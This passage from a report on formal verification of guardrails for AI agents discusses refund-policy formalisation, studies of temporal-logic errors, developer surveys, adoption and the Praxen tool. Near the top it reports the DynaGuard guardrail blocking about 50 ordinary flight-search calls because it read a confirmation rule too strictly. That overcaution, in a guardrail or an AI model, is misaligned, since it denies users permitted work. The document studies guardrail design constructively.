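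A guardrail can also read a policy too strictly when nobody has formalised it. In a test by Anand and colleagues, DynaGuard blocked about 50 calls in a row from an agent that was trying to book a flight, including simple searches. Its stated reason was that the agent needed the customer's confirmation first, but the policy requires confirmation only for actions that update the booking database, such as making or changing a booking. A developer who formalised that rule would have had to list the tools it covers, and would probably have noticed that flight search is not one of them.

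### Checking what a policy means

The person who knows the shop's policy best may be unable to read a formula, but they can judge concrete cases. The developer can write down several refunds, run the rule on each, and ask that person for the right answer. For an order paid by credit card, the result might look like this:

| Refund to | Agent-C's printed rule | Shop manager |
|---|---|---|
| The same credit card | Allow | Allow |
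| The customer's PayPal account | Deny | Deny |
| The customer's own gift card | Allow | Allow |
| A friend's gift card | Allow | Deny |
| The same credit card, since deleted from the account | Allow | Not sure |

The fourth row shows the gap, and the fifth shows a decision the shop still has to make. But this works only if someone thinks of these cases.

A solver can find cases that nobody thought of. If two people, or two models, formalise the same rule separately, the developer can use the solver to look for a refund request that one version allows and the other denies. The developer then asks the manager about it in plain language, for example, "Ana wants her refund on Ben's gift card. Is that allowed?" Either answer shows that at least one version is wrong. If the solver finds no difference, the two versions are equivalent, although both could contain the same mistake.

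Asking the user questions, as VeriGuard does, helps with unclear wording only if the model notices that the wording is unclear. The phrase "an existing gift card", for example, looks clear but doesn't specify whose card it is.

The developer can also link each rule to the sentence it came from, as MENTOR does. A reviewer can then look for sentences without a rule and for rules that are stricter than their sentences. To find overly strict rules, the shop can run a draft policy on recorded conversations and have staff review the calls it would have blocked. A few hundred ordinary returns might show that a rule blocks every customer whose card has expired. These conversations are less likely to include a customer who tries to use somebody else's gift card, so the shop also needs to test the policy on invented attacks.

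Finally, the developer can check whether the examples test a condition by deleting it from the rule and running the examples again. Deleting the account check from the corrected refund rule changes the verdict on the friend's gift card from "deny" to "allow". If the table didn't include that row, every verdict would stay the same, which would show that the examples don't test the account check.

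## Whether developers can and will use these tools

A small shop is unlikely to employ anyone who has used a proof assistant. Its ordinary developers will have to write the refund policy, or supervise a language model that writes it, and correct the policy whenever the tools change. How hard this is depends partly on the notation the policy is written in.

### What each notation asks of a developer

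| Notation | Where it appears | What a Python programmer still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Guardrails AI, AgentSpec's predicates | The library's functions, and how to treat missing data |
| YAML | Microsoft's toolkit | Which settings exist |
| Colang | NeMo Guardrails | Flows, and how messages get their labels |
| Rego | Open Policy Agent, Microsoft's toolkit | Rules that hold only if every line in them does |
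| Cedar | Amazon's policy engine, Microsoft's toolkit | How permits and forbids combine |
| Temporal logic | MENTOR, ContrAgent, MonPoly | Operators that refer to other steps of the trace |
| Lean | LeanGuard | A new programming language, though not how to write proofs |

Take the confirmation rule, which allows a refund only if the customer has confirmed the same order and payment method. In Python, it takes two lines:

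```python
def may_refund(call, confirmations):
    return (call.order, call.method) in confirmations
```

Rego needs more text, but a programmer can still guess what most of it means:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.call.name == "refund"
    some c in input.confirmations
    c.order == input.call.order
    c.method == input.call.method
}
```

In temporal logic, "weak until" ($\mathbf{W}$), which doesn't require the confirmation ever to happen, shortens the earlier formula to:

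$$\neg\text{refund}(o,m)\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{confirm}(o,m)$$

The first two versions need other code to collect the confirmations, whereas a temporal monitor finds them in the trace. All three let one confirmation cover several refunds. In Python, the developer can fix this by deleting each confirmation after use. In temporal logic, the obvious fix is to add a clause that restarts the rule after every refund:

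$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{refund}(o,m) \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\neg\text{refund}(o,m)\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{confirm}(o,m))\big)$$

But $\mathbf{X}$ requires a next step to exist, so any conversation that ends with a refund would violate this clause. The developer has to add an exception for the last step.

### Errors in writing and reading temporal rules

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand temporal logic. Participants wrote formulas for English sentences, explained formulas in English, and judged whether traces satisfied a formula. A first round with 90 students on a university logic course produced a pool of questions. Later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers (22 in formal methods) and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

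| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a wrong formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Gave a wrong English meaning | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Showed a misconception when judging a trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". Suppose the shop wants a receipt immediately after every refund, and the developer writes

$$\text{refund} \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{receipt}$$

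Without a $\mathbf{G}$ in front, this applies only to the first step of the conversation. No conversation starts with a refund, so the guardrail would never enforce the rule.

Some participants added an "always" that didn't belong. A developer thinking "there must always be no refund until the customer confirms" might write $(\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{refund})\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{confirm}$. Unless the confirmation is the first step, this formula forbids refunds for the whole conversation, even after the customer confirms. Greenman and colleagues report a similar formula about a red light, "always red, until not red". They call it impossible to satisfy, but it is true if the light is off at the start.

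These error rates are probably higher than everyday rules would produce, because the researchers picked the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions in the first round, and participants couldn't test what their formulas meant. In 18 cases, a student's formula was correct for another reasonable reading of the English. For example, "Blue will turn on" might or might not require the light to be off first.

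Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, compared temporal logic with two alternatives. One was a set of ready-made patterns, in which the confirmation rule is simply `confirm precedes refund`. The other was a language of event queries, where the author lists the events that change a rule's status:

```
Start:                      temporarily satisfied
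confirm                 ==> permanently satisfied
not confirm until refund ==> permanently violated
```

They randomly assigned 215 computer science students in Vienna to one of the three notations and gave them written material to study for a week. The students then had 90 minutes to formalise five rules about loans, stomach surgery and renovation work involving lead paint. Three experts graded the answers of the 207 students who remained after exclusions. The table shows the average score for correct meaning.

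| | Temporal logic | Event queries | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students with at least a year's work in industry | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Average scores for syntax in temporal logic were about 57%, so many formulas that looked right had the wrong meaning. The students often failed to notice. Master's students using temporal logic agreed 46% of the time that their answer was correct. But the students worked on paper, without a program to catch even simple mistakes.

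The paper itself contains a formula with a doubtful meaning. As a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened", Czepa and colleagues give

$$\neg\text{activity}_2\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{activity}_1$$

But "until" requires activity 1 to happen eventually, which the English sentence doesn't. Half of the 57 students in the other study, and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud, also overlooked this requirement when they translated formulas into English.

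Anand and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that formalisation is difficult even for human experts. Only the results from the 29 researchers support that claim, because the Vienna participants were all students. Still, the researchers' 28% error rate is a good reason not to trust a temporal rule just because a specialist wrote it.

### What people who use verification complain about

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct with tools such as Lean or Dafny, and analysed 29 of the interviews. These were the main difficulties:

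| Difficulty | Interviewees (of 29) |
|---|---|
| The work requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| The tools are slow | 16 |
| Communicating with non-experts is hard | 15 |
| The tools are immature | 13 |
| The tools have a steep learning curve | 12 |
| Constructing the proof is hard | 12 |
| Proofs need maintenance when code changes | 12 |
| The benefits may not justify the cost | 10 |

Each count is the number of interviewees who raised that point in conversation. The counts don't show why other developers avoid verification, because everyone interviewed worked with it and 17 of the original 30 had built tools they used.

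For *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025), Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira surveyed 31 users of programming languages with built-in verification. They found that 64.5% struggled to design proofs the tool would accept. The 18 beginners and 13 experienced users differed clearly on only one of seven difficulties with proofs, although samples this small could easily miss other differences. In answers to an open question, the most frequent complaints were slow tools and poor error messages, with seven mentions each. Most respondents did not find installation a problem.

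Oliveira and colleagues also searched the programming forum Stack Overflow for questions about these languages and found 1,420, of which 530 were about Dafny, the verifier that Soteria uses. A developer who gets stuck therefore has few earlier questions to learn from.

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) lists the top barriers to using formal methods from earlier surveys of experts: poor training, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, poor integration with industrial design, and a steep learning curve. It adds two others, incomplete documentation and terms that differ from tool to tool.

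Not all of these complaints apply to guardrails. Someone who writes a refund rule for Cedar or LeanGuard doesn't have to construct a proof, which was the difficulty that most troubled the 31 survey participants, but they still have to state what the rule means. Eleven of the 29 interviewees said verification is practical only when the requirements are well defined. The refund rule meets that condition fairly well once the shop has decided how to handle cases such as deleted cards, but a rule about what counts as a customer's consent is harder to define.

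The shop also has to decide whether verification is worth the effort. Most interviewees (22 of 29) decided when to verify software based on how critical it was. By that standard, verifying a limit on large bank transfers is easier to justify than verifying a rule about $20 refunds.

### Signs of adoption

The projects with the clearest signs of use come from large companies. Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production, and NVIDIA and Microsoft both released new versions of their toolkits in 2026. Microsoft's toolkit came out in April and reached version 4 by October.

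Among systems that use formal methods, only Cedar has comparable backing. Most of the others are research code, and a company that adopted one might have to maintain it alone. For example, Anand and colleagues provide MENTOR's code at an anonymous address, as is common while a paper is under peer review.

Releases, contributors, downloads and integrations are weak measures of use. Frequent releases show maintainers are active, but Microsoft's four major versions in six months could also mean users had to keep adapting. A contributor may have done no more than correct a spelling mistake. If a company's test server reinstalls a package 100 times a day, it adds about 3,000 downloads a month without protecting any customers. An integration may exist without anybody having switched it on.

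None of these counts shows whether a guardrail blocks calls or only logs them, or which of its checks a company uses. A shop could install NeMo Guardrails to filter rude language and have no rule about refunds. More useful evidence would be the number of agents in production whose tool calls a guardrail can block, and the share of blocked calls that staff later judge legitimate.

### Formal methods that users never see

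The case for optimism is that people can benefit from formal methods without learning them. Amazon's checks of cloud access policies are the best example, since a customer can learn that a policy is too permissive without reading a formula. Rungta reported a billion solver calls a day in 2022, which suggests that lack of training doesn't prevent adoption when specialists build the analysis into a product.

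This works because many companies have the same questions about access, such as whether outsiders can read their data, so specialists can write a query once and offer it to everyone. Some questions about agents are just as general. A vendor could supply a check for whether an agent can read an order before authenticating the customer, and each shop would only have to say which of its tools read orders and which authenticate customers. But a vendor can't know whether a particular shop allows refunds to a deleted card, so somebody at the shop has to decide that.

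Patterns hide less of the logic but can cover more rules. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* describes over 500 temporal properties, more than 90% of which fit a small set of patterns. Specialists translate each pattern into temporal logic once, so users can't leave out an "always", but they can still choose the wrong pattern. For example, `confirm precedes refund` allows several refunds after one confirmation. In the Vienna experiment, the average score for meaning was still only about 50% with patterns.

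VeriPlan adds a model checker to a planning assistant for ordinary users. In a study with 12 participants, model checking improved the perceived quality of the plans and the participants' satisfaction. This suggests that people without training can work with a model checker if the interface is good. But 12 people are too few for a precise estimate, and satisfaction doesn't show whether the formal rules matched what users meant. Mistakes in the rules may also be harder to catch in a refund system than in a personal planner, because someone planning their own day will probably notice an odd result, while a dishonest customer who finds a gap in a refund rule has a reason not to report it.

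### Reviewing what a model drafted

Language models can now write formal rules and proofs, which could remove much of the work that interviewees complained about. Eight of the 29 looked forward to this, and one said AI could "change the cost-benefit landscape". Models have improved a great deal since those interviews.

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof written by a model, so a developer who trusts Lean doesn't need to follow every step. A person still needs to review the rule the proof is about, because a formula with correct syntax can easily have the wrong meaning, as the Planetarium results showed.

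The study of temporal logic gives a rough idea of how well people might do at this review. Participants made about half as many errors when reading formulas as when writing them, so having a model write the first draft could help. But someone reviewing 20 rules would misread three at the researchers' error rate of 15%, and nearly five at the students' rate of 23%. A reviewer who misreads a rule may still notice a mistake in it, and most rules are probably easier than the questions in the study. Still, one reader's approval isn't strong evidence that a policy is right. One of the interviewees found specifications "harder to understand than the code".

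Concrete cases are a better basis for the review. Participants made fewer errors when judging traces than when translating formulas, although yes-or-no questions are also easier to guess correctly. Many of the students who mistranslated one formula described a light that blinks forever, but the formula also accepts a light that never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suggest that the students might have avoided this mistake if they had also been asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

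The interviewees also often used concrete examples and counterexamples to explain results to non-experts. Both findings support reviewing a drafted refund rule by looking at sample refunds, as in the previous section, rather than by reading its formula.

### Praxen and policies in plain English

Praxen, an open-source tool from June 2026, requires no formal notation. According to Help Net Security's *Praxen*, a team writes a "Worker Remit", a formatted text document that lists the agent's mission, authorised tools, contacts and forbidden actions. A coding agent then compares the remit with the source code, settings, logs and other documents, and reports where they differ. Teams install Praxen as a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and run it before deployment and again at each release.

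Praxen's developers use "verification" to mean a language model's assessment of the evidence, with references to the files behind each finding, rather than a mathematical proof. Praxen doesn't block tool calls while the agent is working. Exabeam, the company behind it, has a separate product for monitoring deployed agents and hopes eventually to use the same remit for both.

For the shop, one sentence in the remit could require refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's account. Praxen might then report that the refund tool never checks who owns a gift card. A solver given only the formal policy couldn't find that fault in the tool's code. A developer could also understand Praxen's finding and check it in the cited file.

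If Praxen finds nothing, however, the shop can't conclude that the code is correct. Praxen can give different findings when run twice on the same evidence, and it may only sample large logs. Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI officer, told Help Net Security that the major findings are very stable. For compliance work, he recommends running the analysis several times, reporting the median and range, and combining the important findings.

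Repeating the analysis helps catch omissions that happen by chance. If each run independently had a 70% chance of finding the missing ownership check, at least one of three runs would find it about 97% of the time. But if the model treats "a gift card on the customer's account" as any valid gift card, it may make the same mistake in every run. Testing the refund tool with a card from another account would expose the fault, and any developer at the shop could write that test.
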